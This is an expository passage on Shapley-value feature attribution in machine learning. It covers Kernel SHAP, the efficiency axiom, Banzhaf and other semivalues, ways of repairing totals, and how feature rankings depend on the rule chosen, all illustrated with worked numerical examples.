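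### How Kernel SHAP makes the scores add up

Computing Shapley values directly requires the model's output for all 2ᴹ subsets. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, estimates them from a sample of subsets by fitting g to the model's outputs. It chooses φ₀, …, φ_M to minimise

Σ weight(S) × [f_x(S) − g(S)]², with weight(S) = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)],

where s is the size of S and g(S) is the output of g when the features in S are switched on. Lundberg and Lee proved that, if the sum covers all subsets, the solution is the Shapley value. While preparing the paper, they discovered that Charnes and colleagues had published an equivalent result in econometrics in 1988.

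Efficiency comes from the weights on the empty and full subsets. The denominator is zero when s = 0 or s = M, so both weights are infinite. Any error on these subsets would make the loss infinite, so g has to match f exactly on both. Matching on the empty set forces φ₀ = f_x(∅), and matching on the full set then forces the scores to sum to the prediction gap. *FastSHAP* (2021), which trains a neural network to produce the scores directly, writes this second condition as an explicit "efficiency constraint".

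In the three-feature AND game, every subset except the full set is worth 0, so scores of 0 would fit them all perfectly. The scores are 1/3 each only because the constraint requires them to sum to 1.

For the flat, all single features and pairs have the same weight, 1/3. The constraint b + s + p = 75 links each single feature to the pair of the other two. For the balcony, the single-feature error is 10 − b. The view and the parking space are worth 45 together, and g gives them 75 − b, so the error for that pair is b − 30. The sum of the two squared errors is smallest at b = 20, halfway between the balcony's stand-alone worth and its leave-one-out score. The same calculation gives 40 for the view and 15 for the parking space. In the AND game, the halfway points are 1/2 for each feature and sum to 3/2 rather than 1, so the constraint lowers each score by 1/6.

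Splitting the scores into their average and their deviations from it also shows the role of efficiency. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) shows that a regression without the two extreme subsets can find the deviations, and that adding an equal share of the prediction gap to each one gives the scores. The flat's deviations are −5, 15 and −10, and the equal share is 75/3 = 25.

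Software can't use infinite weights, so Lundberg and Lee suggest using the two constraints to eliminate two of the unknowns. Another option is to give both subsets a very large weight, such as the 10⁶ that *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) mentions. In the AND game, this changes each score by much less than a millionth. LIME minimises the same kind of sum, but its heuristically chosen weights are all finite, so its scores need not add up.

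Kernel SHAP imposes the efficiency constraint whatever subsets it samples, so even a poor estimate has the correct total. Users therefore can't judge from the total whether the sample was large enough.

### A tree method that adds up but is inconsistent

The Saabas method, an unpublished heuristic for decision trees, illustrates the difference between local accuracy and consistency. It follows an input down the tree and credits each change in the average output to the feature the tree has just tested. These changes add up to the output minus the overall average, for the same reason that contributions in a fixed order do.

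Lundberg and colleagues (2018) compare two small trees that predict a risk score from fever and cough. Each of the four symptom combinations has the same number of patients. Model A outputs 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. Model B adds 10 to Model A's score whenever the patient has a cough, so it outputs 90 for both symptoms and 10 for a cough alone.

Model A tests for fever first. For a patient with both symptoms, the average output rises from 20 to 40 after the fever test and to 80 after the cough test. Model B tests for cough first, and the average rises from 25 to 50 and then to 90.

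| | Cough's contribution alone | Cough's contribution after fever | Saabas: fever, cough | SHAP: fever, cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 40 | 20, 40 | 30, 30 |
| Model B | 25 | 45 | 40, 25 | 30, 35 |

Both of cough's marginal contributions are 5 higher in model B. Its SHAP score rises by 5, but its Saabas score falls from 40 to 25.

Lundberg and colleagues (2019) attribute this to the method's use of a single order. They reason that Saabas scores don't average over all orders, so they differ from SHAP scores and must be inconsistent. This inference fails because it relies on the uniqueness theorem without symmetry, and a method that uses the same single order for every model is also consistent. The Saabas method is inconsistent because its order depends on the tree. If both trees had tested for fever first, cough would have scored 40 in model A and 45 in model B.

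The Saabas method is not a value, because the game does not determine its scores. If we rebuilt model A with the cough test first, its output would stay the same for every patient, but the two Saabas scores would swap. Sundararajan and Najmi found a similar problem in Deep SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for neural networks, which applies the Shapley value layer by layer. When a network computes x₁x₂x₃, the scores are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if it multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, but 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first. Both sets add up to 1, but neither gives the three inputs equal scores, as symmetry requires.

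The 2019 paper also proves that, for binary features, Saabas scores averaged over trees that test all the features in random order converge to SHAP scores as the number of trees goes to infinity. Every order then occurs equally often, as in the random ordering of players that defines the Shapley value.

### The theorem does not choose the game

Everything so far takes f_x(S) as given, but its value depends on how we treat absent features. The three usual treatments give three games, which *InstaSHAP* (2025) calls *baseline* (fixed reference values), *marginal* (an average over values drawn from the data regardless of the features present) and *conditional* (an average over values likely given the features present).

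Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional game. To compute it, they suggested assuming that the features are independent, which gives the marginal game. The two games are the same if the features are in fact independent. *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for conditional Shapley values, points out that researchers now treat the two as different methods.

An example from Il Idrissi and colleagues shows what happens when features are correlated. The model is f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, and both features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is ρ, which is also the model's average output. The conditional Shapley score of feature 1 is

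x₁ + x₁x₂/2 + (ρ/2)(x₁ + x₁² − x₂ − x₂² − 1),

and its marginal score works out as x₁ + x₁x₂/2 − ρ/2. Swapping the subscripts gives the scores of feature 2.

Suppose ρ = 0.8, x₁ = −1 and x₂ = −2. The output is −1 and the average output is 0.8, so the prediction gap is −1.8.

| Game | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −1.8 | −2.8 | −1.8 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
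| Conditional | −1.8 | −1.2 | −1.8 | −1.2 | −0.6 |

The games differ only in v({2}), the average output when we know only that x₂ = −2. In the marginal game, x₁ still averages 0, so v({2}) = −2. In the conditional game, a low x₂ makes a low x₁ likely, so x₁ averages −1.6 and v({2}) = −1.6 − 2 + 3.2 = −0.4. As a result, feature 2 lowers the prediction more in the marginal game, but feature 1 does in the conditional game. Both pairs of scores sum to −1.8, and each pair is the only one that satisfies the axioms in its game.

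Il Idrissi and colleagues object that the conditional scores do not reflect the model's formula, since x₂² affects the score of feature 1. They prefer a third game, which separates the effects of correlated features and gives feature 1 a score of x₁ + x₁x₂/2. In the example, this game gives scores of 0 and −1, which sum to the output, −1, instead of its difference from the average. The total therefore also depends on the choice of game.

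### Credit for features the model ignores

The conditional game can also give credit to a feature that the model never uses. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the model outputs y² and ignores x. Almost all the data consist of two equally common cases, x = 1 with y = 1 and x = 1 with y = 2, so the average output is about 2.5. The case to be explained is a very rare one with x = 5 and y = 5, for which the output is 25. Knowing either x = 5 or y = 5 is enough to identify this case. Each feature alone is therefore worth the full gap of 22.5, as are both together, so each scores 11.25. In the marginal game, x scores 0 and y scores 22.5.

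The null-player condition does not prevent this, because it applies to the game, not the model. Although x is irrelevant to the model's formula, learning x changes the expected output, so x is not a null player in the conditional game. Symmetry also applies only to the game, so two features with identical roles in the model's formula can get different SHAP scores, even when their values are identical, if their distributions in the data differ.

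Sundararajan and Najmi saw the effect in real data too. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features, and the model used only three. The other seven still had nonzero conditional scores based on the training data. An auditor checking whether a model uses a protected characteristic could therefore reach the wrong conclusion. They also point out that if each of a patient's feature values is unique in the data, any one of them identifies the patient, and all ten features get the same score.

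The marginal game avoids this, but it evaluates the model on combinations of features that may never occur, such as a tall person's height with a small child's weight. *shapr* warns that the model's output has little practical relevance there. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional game as the standard choice, while Sarpong and Commey report that Kernel SHAP uses the marginal game by default. The marginal game is suited to finding which inputs the model responds to, and the conditional game to finding which facts about a case are informative about the model's output. Both games satisfy the assumptions of Young's theorem, so his axioms don't determine which one to use.

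### Baselines and paths

Sundararajan and Najmi tried to determine both the game and the rule by stating axioms about the model itself. For example, they require that a feature's score stay the same when its units change from Celsius to Fahrenheit. They conclude that the only suitable method is the Shapley value of the baseline game. Their final statement does not list efficiency as a condition, although they derive it from a theorem that does. They may regard efficiency as part of how the attribution problem is framed. Without efficiency the statement is false, because the Banzhaf value of the baseline game also meets all the listed conditions.

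Their result still lets the user choose the baseline. If we compare the flat with one that already has a balcony, the baseline output is 310 and the prediction gap is 65. The balcony now scores 0, the view 50 and the parking space 15. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this freedom useful. Someone explaining a rejected loan application can choose a baseline with the applicant's age, so that only things the applicant could change receive attribution.

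Uniqueness also depends on treating each feature as either present or absent. Integrated Gradients, a method for models with smooth outputs, gradually moves all features from their baseline to their actual values and credits each with its part of the change along the way. It is efficient, linear and symmetric, and it gives unused features 0. For the model (x₁ + x₂)³ with x₁ = 5, x₂ = 1 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives the features 180 and 36, while the Shapley value of the baseline game gives them 170 and 46. Both pairs add up to the prediction gap of 216.

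## What is lost when feature scores no longer add up?

The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients divide the gap of 216 differently, but both sets of scores add up to 216, so each score is a share of the gap. Scores from any other semivalue are still in the model's units, but they need not add up to the gap, so they can't be read as shares of it. Van der Laan and van den Brink (1998) single this out as an important difference between the Shapley and Banzhaf values. How much it matters depends on how people use the scores.

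Suppose a model prices flats at 300 and adds 60 only if a flat has a balcony, a sea view and a lift. For a flat with all three, the output is 360 and the prediction gap is 60. The Shapley value gives each feature 20, the Banzhaf value gives each 15, and leave-one-out gives each 60.

### Uses that depend on the total

People may want to read a score as a share of the gap. The balcony's Shapley score is 20 of the 60, or a third. The Banzhaf scores assign a quarter of the gap to each of the three features and leave the last quarter unassigned. Leave-one-out assigns the whole gap to each feature. Dividing the balcony's Banzhaf score by the sum of the Banzhaf scores does give a third, but a third of 45, which is not an amount that the model added to the price. Efficiency alone does not make shares sensible. If scores of 200, −140 and 15 sum to a gap of 75, it would be odd to say that the first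 feature accounts for 267% of it.

A *waterfall chart* draws the scores as bars laid end to end, starting at the baseline. As *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) explains, the last bar ends at the prediction because SHAP values sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. For our flat, the Shapley bars run from 300 to 320, 340 and then 360, which is the prediction. The Banzhaf bars stop at 345, and the leave-one-out bars overshoot to 480.

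Starting the chart at a different value doesn't help. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) credits Hammer and Holzman with showing that Banzhaf scores come from the additive model that best fits the worths of all subsets, weighted equally. The result requires a free constant term. With that term, the fitted prices here are 285 for the bare flat and 330 for the full flat. A chart from 285 to 330 would match the scores, but neither endpoint would match the original model's output.

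Even Shapley scores must be read on the scale of the output they add up to. The 2026 comparison includes a person whose predicted log-odds of earning more than $50,000 a year are −6.75, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.1%. The bars end at −6.75, but we can't relabel them as percentage points because the conversion from log-odds to probability is not linear. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), a user study of explanation charts, describes a similar problem in the software ELI5, whose contributions for one type of tree model sum to an output score that is not directly the predicted probability.

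Efficiency also lets us explain the difference between two predictions. If both explanations use the same baseline, the differences between their feature scores add up to the difference between the outputs. For example, a flat with the balcony and the view but no lift costs 300, and all its scores are 0. Its Shapley scores differ from those of the flat with all three features by 20 per feature, which accounts for the whole price difference of 60. The Banzhaf scores account for only 45.

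Comparing one feature's scores across inputs is also harder. Suppose the model also adds 60 if a flat has a balcony, a garden, a garage and a cellar. In a flat with only those four features, the balcony's Shapley score is 15, a quarter of the premium, down from a third in the first flat. Its Banzhaf score is 7.5, half of what it was in the first flat. That score correctly measures the balcony's average effect when coin tosses decide which other features are present, but it doesn't mean that the balcony's share of an equal premium has halved.

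The Banzhaf value can give every feature a score of 0 even when the prediction gap is nonzero, which an efficient rule cannot do. For example, a model might output 1 when an odd number of its three features are present and 0 otherwise. Adding a feature raises the output by 1 when neither or both of the others are present, and lowers it by 1 when only one is, which can happen in two ways. The Banzhaf value weights these four cases equally, so every score is 0 although the gap is 1. The Shapley scores are 1/3 each and sum to 1.

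*Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a guide to choosing attribution rules for explanation, requires at least one feature to have a nonzero score unless the game is worth 0 for every subset. It shows that the Banzhaf value violates this requirement with a three-feature game worth 0 for the empty and full sets and 1 for every other subset. The example does not distinguish the Banzhaf value from the Shapley value, whose scores are also all 0 because the full and empty sets have the same worth and the features are interchangeable.

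Finally, programmers can test an implementation of an efficient rule by checking that its scores add up to the gap, which takes only two model outputs to compute. The misprinted SHAP formula fails this test in van Batenburg's example, where its scores add up to 1 instead of 2. But the test doesn't detect an error if the code swaps two features' scores. It also misses code that uses Banzhaf weights by mistake if the model has no interactions larger than a pair, so catching that mistake requires a model with at least a three-way interaction.

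The scores from a Banzhaf implementation should also add up to a particular total, but with ten features, calculating that total requires the worths of more than 700 subsets, which is about as much work as calculating the scores themselves. Testing the code on small games with known scores is easier.

### How far off the total can be

In an AND game on t features, each feature has a Banzhaf score of 1/2ᵗ⁻¹, so the scores add up to t/2ᵗ⁻¹. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) measures how far apart the Banzhaf and Shapley rules are by the difference between a feature's Banzhaf score and its Shapley score of 1/t.

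An OR game is worth 1 when at least one of its t features is present. Adding a feature changes the worth only when the others are all absent. In the coin tosses, the others are as likely to be all absent as all present, so the Banzhaf total is again t/2ᵗ⁻¹.

When t is at least 2, leave-one-out scores add up to t in the AND game and 0 in the OR game. Removing any feature from the full AND game lowers its worth from 1 to 0, so every feature scores 1. Removing one from the full OR game leaves its worth at 1 because another feature remains, so every feature scores 0.

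| Number of features | Shapley total, AND or OR | Banzhaf total, AND or OR | Leave-one-out total, AND | Leave-one-out total, OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.31 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.02 | 10 | 0 |

Banzhaf totals can also be much too large. For a model with ten features that outputs 1 when at least k of them are present, the total is 10 × C(9, k − 1)/512. This is 0.02 for k = 1, 0.18 for k = 2, 0.70 for k = 3, 1.64 for k = 4 and 2.46 for k = 5, and the same values repeat in reverse order from k = 6 to k = 10. No single correction factor works for every k, because bringing the total to 1 takes a factor of about 51 for k = 10 (the AND game) and about 0.4 for k = 5.

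The scores can even have a nonzero sum when the full set and the empty set are worth the same. In another of Naudot and colleagues' examples, the empty set, feature 1 alone and all three features together are worth 0, and every other subset is worth 1. The Banzhaf scores are −1/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which sum to 1/4. The Shapley scores are −1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which sum to 0.

One response is to require a different total. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) defines *γ-efficiency*, under which the scores must sum to a quantity γ that need not be the prediction gap. Any rule satisfies this if we set γ to the sum of its scores. The condition is therefore informative only if we choose γ independently of the rule, and it helps readers only if they can interpret γ.

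### Repairing the total

We could also make the scores sum to the gap by multiplying them all by the same factor or by adding the same amount to each. *The Least Square Nucleolus is a Normalized Banzhaf Value* credits both methods to a 1992 paper by Hammer and Holzman. *Individual weighted excess and least square values* credits the multiplicative one to Dubey and Shapley instead.

Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo (1998), in *The Family of Least Square Values for Transferable Utility Games*, extended the additive repair to semivalues in general. According to *Matrix approach to consistency of the additive efficient normalization of semivalues*, they did so because the Shapley value is the only semivalue that is efficient without this repair.

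We can compare the repairs on a game with five features. Features 1, 2 and 3 together add 1 only if all three are present, feature 4 always adds 1, and feature 5 adds nothing. The gap is 2, but the Banzhaf scores sum to 1.75.

| Rule | Features 1, 2, 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 | Axioms it violates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 0 | efficiency |
| Banzhaf, multiplied by 8/7 | 0.29, 0.29, 0.29 | 1.14 | 0 | linearity, dummy player |
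| Banzhaf, plus 0.05 each | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 1.05 | 0.05 | null player, dummy player |
| Banzhaf, shortfall to one member of each group | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 0 | symmetry |
| Shapley | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 0 | none |

#### Multiplying

In the earlier four-feature example, multiplying the scores by 8/7 breaks linearity and gives feature 4 more than the 1 it always adds. This rescaling also violates strong monotonicity. If a retrained model lost the interaction among features 1, 2 and 3, feature 4's score would fall from 1.14 to 1, even though its marginal contributions would be unchanged.

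No factor can rescale the scores to match the gap if they sum to 0 and the gap is nonzero, as in the model that outputs 1 for an odd number of features. Rescaling also works badly when the sum is close to 0. If we give that model a fourth feature that always adds 0.01, the Banzhaf scores are 0, 0, 0 and 0.01, and the gap is 1.01. Multiplying the scores by 101 corrects the total, but it credits the entire gap to the feature that added 0.01.

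If the sum and the gap have opposite signs, the factor is negative and every nonzero score changes sign. If the gap is 0 and the sum is not, the factor is 0 and every score becomes 0, as in Naudot and colleagues' game with Banzhaf scores of −1/4, 1/4 and 1/4.

#### Adding

Addition always works arithmetically, and it preserves linearity and symmetry, but it credits feature 5 with 0.05 for doing nothing. Alonso-Meijide and colleagues give a smaller example, an AND game on three players plus one null player. The Banzhaf scores of the first three rise from 0.25 to 0.3125, and the null player gets 0.0625. (They print 0.1875 for the null player, but the four scores would then sum to 1.125 instead of 1.)

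The additive repair can give irrelevant features more credit in total than relevant ones. Suppose a model has 100 features but its output is an AND of only ten of them. The Banzhaf values sum to 0.02, so the repair adds 0.0098 to each of the 100 features. The 90 irrelevant features then receive 88% of the total credit.

Additive repair can also make a positive score negative. In another example from Alonso-Meijide and colleagues, five players' Banzhaf scores sum to 2.4 in a game worth 2, so the repair subtracts 0.08 from each. Player 1 never lowers the worth of any group, but its score falls from 0.0375 to −0.0425. A truncated version of the repair prevents this by stopping at 0 and taking the rest of the reduction from the other players. Player 2's score then falls from 0.0875 to 0, so two players who contribute look like null players.

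Even when these problems don't arise, the choice of repair affects how two players compare. In a weighted vote that Alonso-Meijide and colleagues describe, the strongest of five voters has a Banzhaf score of 9/16 and the weakest has 3/16, a ratio of 3 to 1. The five scores sum to 27/16. Multiplying them all by the same factor to make them sum to 1 preserves the ratio but reduces the difference from 0.375 to 0.22. Adding the same negative amount to each score instead preserves the difference, but the two scores become 0.425 and 0.05, a ratio of 8.5 to 1.

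With three features, however, the additive repair turns Banzhaf scores into Shapley scores. Under any semivalue, the difference between two players' scores depends only on the sums of neighbouring weights, pₛ + pₛ₊₁. By the recursion for null players, these sums equal the same semivalue's weights in games with one fewer player. For three players, they are therefore the two-player weights, which are 1/2 and 1/2 under both rules. The differences between players' scores are then the same under both rules, and the repair makes the totals equal, so the repaired Banzhaf scores equal the Shapley scores. The two rules' weights differ when there are three or more players, so the repaired scores can differ from Shapley scores when there are four or more features, which a test on three features would not reveal.

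### Why no repair keeps every other axiom

By Shapley's theorem, the Shapley value is the only efficient rule that is linear and symmetric and gives null players 0. A rule repaired to be efficient therefore violates at least one of those three conditions, unless it produces the Shapley value in every game. Multiplying the scores to make them add up violates linearity, while adding a correction to them violates the null-player condition.

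We can keep both by giving up symmetry instead. For each unanimity game, we calculate the Banzhaf shortfall and give it to the group's lowest-numbered member. In the five-feature game, feature 1 then gets 0.5 while features 2 and 3 get 0.25 each, although all three contribute identically.

More careful repairs have the same problem. We could add the shortfall only to features that interact with others, so that null and dummy players keep their correct scores. In the five-feature game, this gives features 1, 2 and 3 a score of 1/3 each and leaves feature 4 at 1 and feature 5 at 0, which matches the Shapley value.

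Now suppose features 4 and 5 are worth 1 together and nothing separately. Their Banzhaf scores of 1/2 each sum to 1, so only the other three features have a shortfall. But all five features now interact, so each gets a fifth of the shortfall of 0.25. Features 4 and 5 therefore score 0.55 each, whereas linearity would require 0.5. To preserve linearity, we have to divide each group's shortfall among that group's own members. If we also divide it equally, as symmetry requires, each member of a group of t features gets 1/t, which gives us the Shapley value again.

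A report can also leave the scores unchanged and show the remainder separately. The waterfall chart for the flat with the 60 premium would then have a fourth bar of 15, labelled as not assigned to any feature. This keeps every axiom that the Banzhaf value satisfies, because no feature's score changes. But the remainder can be 0 even when features interact, as the balcony and view do in the flat priced at 375, so it does not measure how much they interact. It can also be negative, as in the majority game, where it is −1/2.

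### What survives without efficiency

Semivalues other than the Shapley value lose efficiency but keep the rest of Shapley's axioms. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) describes them as of limited use for sharing costs fairly but widely used to measure power. Probabilistic values, a wider family, also satisfy linearity and the null-player condition but not always symmetry, according to *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*.

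These properties support several uses that don't involve a total. The colour of the front door still scores 0, the parking space still scores 15, and features that contribute identically still get equal scores. A feature that never lowers the output can't get a negative score, and a feature's score can't fall if all its marginal contributions are at least as large in a new model. If a forest averages the outputs of its decision trees, linearity means that each feature's score for the forest is the average of its scores for the individual trees.

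Sarpong and Commey point out that if an input differs from the baseline in exactly one feature and the output changes, efficiency guarantees that feature a nonzero score. In this common special case, semivalues provide the same guarantee without efficiency, provided that absent features take their baseline values. The changed feature is then a dummy player, so its score equals the whole change in output, and the other features are null players, which score zero.

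### Shapley estimates that don't add up

Exact Shapley scores always sum to the gap, but estimates may not. If we sample subsets separately for each feature, the errors are unlikely to cancel. If we instead average marginal contributions over random orderings of all the features, the estimates always add up, however few orderings we sample. These estimates, like Kernel SHAP's, can still be inaccurate even though their total is correct.

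The neural network in *FastSHAP* predicts Shapley scores directly, and its raw predictions need not sum to the gap. The paper calls the difference between the gap and this sum the *efficiency gap* and describes two remedies. One is a training penalty that grows with the efficiency gap, and the other is the additive repair, which divides the efficiency gap equally among the features. The main experiments on tabular data used the additive repair during both training and use, with the penalty set to zero because the repair already enforced efficiency.

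They also proved that, when the estimates have the wrong total, the additive repair brings them closer to the true Shapley scores. The true scores lie on the plane of all lists with the correct total, and correcting the total by adding the same amount to each estimate moves the list to the nearest point on that plane. By Pythagoras's theorem, the sum of squared errors falls by the square of the efficiency gap, divided by the number of features.

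For example, the flat priced at 375 has Shapley scores of 20, 40 and 15. If the estimates are 18, 36 and 15, they sum to 69 instead of 75, so the repair adds 2 to each and gives 20, 38 and 17. The sum of squared errors falls from 20 to 8, a reduction of 6²/3 = 12. But the repair can make an individual score worse, as it does for the parking space, whose score was correct before and is now too high.

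This is the same operation that gives credit to irrelevant features under the Banzhaf value, but with Shapley scores it reduces estimation error. Shapley scores that don't sum to the gap must contain such error, and the repair removes the part that all the scores share. Exact Banzhaf scores may not sum to the gap, so forcing them to do so moves them away from the quantity they were meant to measure.

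Uncertainty ranges for Shapley scores can also fail to add up. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* calculates how far each Shapley score in a decision tree could move if a fixed number of unlabelled examples were added to its leaves. In its most cautious version, the lower end of each feature's range assumes the allocation and labels that are worst for that feature. Each altered tree's Shapley scores still add up, but different features may have different worst cases, so the lower ends need not sum to any gap that the altered tree could produce.

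### Do readers use the sum?

Research from 2025 and 2026 offers little direct evidence of what is lost when feature scores no longer add up. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. One of the explanations showed SHAP scores. Participants generally understood what the explanations stated, but often invented plausible answers when they wanted information that was missing. For instance, some inferred a feature's importance from a curve that did not show it.

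Xuan and colleagues note that many technical properties of an explanation, including additivity, are not apparent from the explanation itself. In a further online study with 316 participants, a conversational assistant that explained what each chart could not support helped people recognise unfounded conclusions. This suggests that readers of a Banzhaf chart may need to be told that its bars are not parts of the prediction gap, although it does not show that readers would otherwise add up the bars.

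Other studies are no more conclusive. The 2025 study of explanation charts included SHAP waterfall plots and force plots, which show the same scores as sections of a single bar. For comparability, every design used the same contribution values for a given scenario, so the study can show effects of the design but not whether it matters that the numbers add up.

*The explanation dialogues* (2025) studied what experts require from explanations under European data protection law. Participants described a SHAP plot as "somewhat useful", "uninformative" or "too difficult for me", and two thought such explanations could be misleading. These comments concern whether people can understand the plot. A 2018 experiment by Lundberg and colleagues is more relevant to whether people want scores that add up to a total, but the researchers told participants to split 60 points between a fever and a cough,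 so the experiment could not test whether they wanted this.

Sarpong and Commey list as open questions which axioms people actually endorse and whether satisfying those axioms makes explanations more useful. Meanwhile, they propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report feature scores, which they present as a suggestion and not an agreed standard. Four items bear on the total:

- which output the scores explain, such as a probability or log-odds;
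- whether the researchers normalised, clipped or otherwise transformed the scores for display;
- which axioms the method satisfies and which it does not;
- how large the approximation error is.

Rescaling scores for display so that the largest is 1 generally destroys the correct total, even for exact Shapley scores. Many familiar methods already fail to satisfy the efficiency axiom before any rescaling. Sarpong and Commey's examples include raw gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each input, and occlusion, which hides one part of an image at a time.

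None of the ten items requires the sum of the scores. A report could print it alongside the baseline, the prediction and the remainder. For the flat with the 60 premium, the baseline is 300, the prediction is 360 and the Banzhaf scores sum to 45, which leaves a remainder of 15.

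## Does efficiency matter if only the ranking of features is used?

People often use feature scores only to rank the features. They show the five highest on a chart, or keep the top ten for a simpler model, and never add the scores up. Kwon and Zou argue that efficiency is not essential for this. Multiplying all the Shapley scores by the same positive number keeps the features in the same order, although the scores no longer sum to the prediction gap. Doubling the scores of the flat priced at 375 gives 40 for the balcony, 80 for the view and 30 for the parking space. They sum to 150 instead of 75, but the view still ranks first and the parking space last.

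### Rescaling scores and changing weights

Rescaling the scores does preserve their order, and so does adding the same amount to each, so we can't tell from the order alone whether the scores sum to the total. But the other semivalues that Kwon and Zou substitute for the Shapley value are not rescaled versions of it. They weight the subset sizes differently, which can change the order.

Suppose a model's output rises by 10 if five particular features are all present, and by 1 whenever a sixth feature is present.

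| Rule | Each of the five | Sixth feature | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone worth | 0 | 1 | the sixth |
| Banzhaf | 0.625 | 1 | the sixth |
| Beta Shapley, α = 2, β = 1 | 0.67 | 1 | the sixth |
| Shapley | 2 | 1 | the five |
| Beta Shapley, α = 1, β = 2 | 3.33 | 1 | the five |
| Leave-one-out | 10 | 1 | the five |

The Banzhaf scores sum to 4.125 instead of 11, but correcting the total does not restore the Shapley order. Multiplying every score by 8/3 gives 1.67 for each of the five and 2.67 for the sixth, and adding an equal share of the shortfall to each score instead gives 1.77 and 2.15. Efficiency affects the order only because it determines a semivalue's weights.

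Which order is better depends on how many features we keep. If we keep only one, it should be the sixth, since each of the other five is worth nothing alone. If we keep five, the group of five is worth 10, while the sixth feature and four of the group are worth 1. A common measure called *inclusion AUC* (area under the curve) sums the worths of the top feature, the top two, and so on up to the full set. The total is 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 10 + 11 = 21 for the Shapley order and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 11 = 16 for the Banzhaf order.

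The Shapley value does particularly well in this kind of game. Under inclusion AUC, the group should come first if it is worth more than 5, which is exactly when its members' Shapley scores exceed 1. The Banzhaf value ranks the group first only when it is worth more than 16. Other games favour other weights, as the experiments below show.

### When do semivalues agree on the order?

Under any semivalue, the difference between the scores of features i and j is

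score(i) − score(j) = Σ (pₛ + pₛ₊₁) × [ v(S with i) − v(S with j) ],

where the sum runs over all subsets S that contain neither feature. If i is worth at least as much as j alongside every such subset, no bracket is negative, so every semivalue ranks i at least as high as j. The view beats the balcony in this way. It is worth 30 against 10 alone, and 45 against 25 alongside the parking space.

In a weighted voting game, replacing a member of a winning coalition with a voter who has more votes never makes the coalition lose, so the Shapley and Banzhaf values rank the voters in the same order. *On ordinal equivalence of power measures given by regular semivalues* extends this result to all semivalues with positive weights and to a wider class of voting games.

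Features often can't be compared so simply. On its own, the parking space is worth 15 and the balcony 10, but the parking space and the view together are worth 45, while the balcony and the view are worth 60. The balcony's score is 10 + 20m₁, where m₁ is the mean of the semivalue's distribution, so the balcony outranks the parking space only if m₁ exceeds 1/4. The Beta Shapley value with α = 4 and β = 1 has a mean of 1/5, so it ranks the parking space above the balcony.

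Saari and Sieberg, in *Some Surprising Properties of Power Indices*, describe a 15-player game in which different power indices produce over a trillion of the roughly 1.3 trillion possible rankings without ties. Merlin and Laruelle (2002), in *Different least square values, different rankings*, show that several semivalues can rank the players completely differently even in convex games, where a player's marginal contribution never falls as the group grows.

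Saari and Sieberg also report that the Shapley and Banzhaf rankings always agree with three players but can be opposite with more. With three players, the two rules give the same differences between players' scores, so the rankings agree and the additive repair turns Banzhaf scores into Shapley scores.

Suppose a semivalue ranks the players exactly as the Shapley value does in every game with n players. Then the difference between any two players' scores always has the same sign under both rules. By the difference formula, these differences are weighted sums, and two weighted sums always have the same sign only if one set of weights is a multiple of the other. By the recursion for null players, both sets are semivalue weights for n − 1 players, so they have the same total and must be equal. The semivalue therefore gives exactly the Shapley scores in every game with n − 1 players.

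If a semivalue always ranks features in the same order as the Shapley value, for every n, then it is the Shapley value and so is efficient, even though a ranking alone does not depend on the total.

### Semivalues as least-squares fits

Li and Yu (2024), in *One Sample Fits All*, connect these rankings to regression. Suppose we approximate a game by an additive model, b plus the sum of θᵢ over the features in S, and choose b and the θᵢ to minimise

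Σ weight(S) × [ v(S) − b − Σ θᵢ ]².

If each subset of size t, other than the empty and full sets, has weight pₜ₋₁ + pₜ, then each θᵢ equals feature i's semivalue score plus a constant shared by all features, so the fit and the semivalue rank the features in the same order.

This holds because, in the best fit, the weighted errors on the subsets containing i sum to zero, as do those on the subsets containing j. When we subtract one condition from the other, the terms for subsets containing both features cancel. It follows that θᵢ − θⱼ is a weighted average of v(S with i) − v(S with j), with the same weights as in the difference formula.

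In the six-feature game, the order depends on how much weight the fit gives to the subset of five features without the sixth. That subset is worth 10, and its weight is 1/5 in the Shapley fit and 1/16 in the Banzhaf fit. Each of the five therefore scores 10/5 − 1 = 1 higher than the sixth under Shapley, but 1 − 10/16 = 0.375 lower under Banzhaf.

For the Shapley value, the regression weights are proportional to those of Kernel SHAP. Kernel SHAP's efficiency constraint shifts every score by the same constant, so it never changes the ranking. For weighted Banzhaf values, suitable weights on the empty and full sets make this constant zero.

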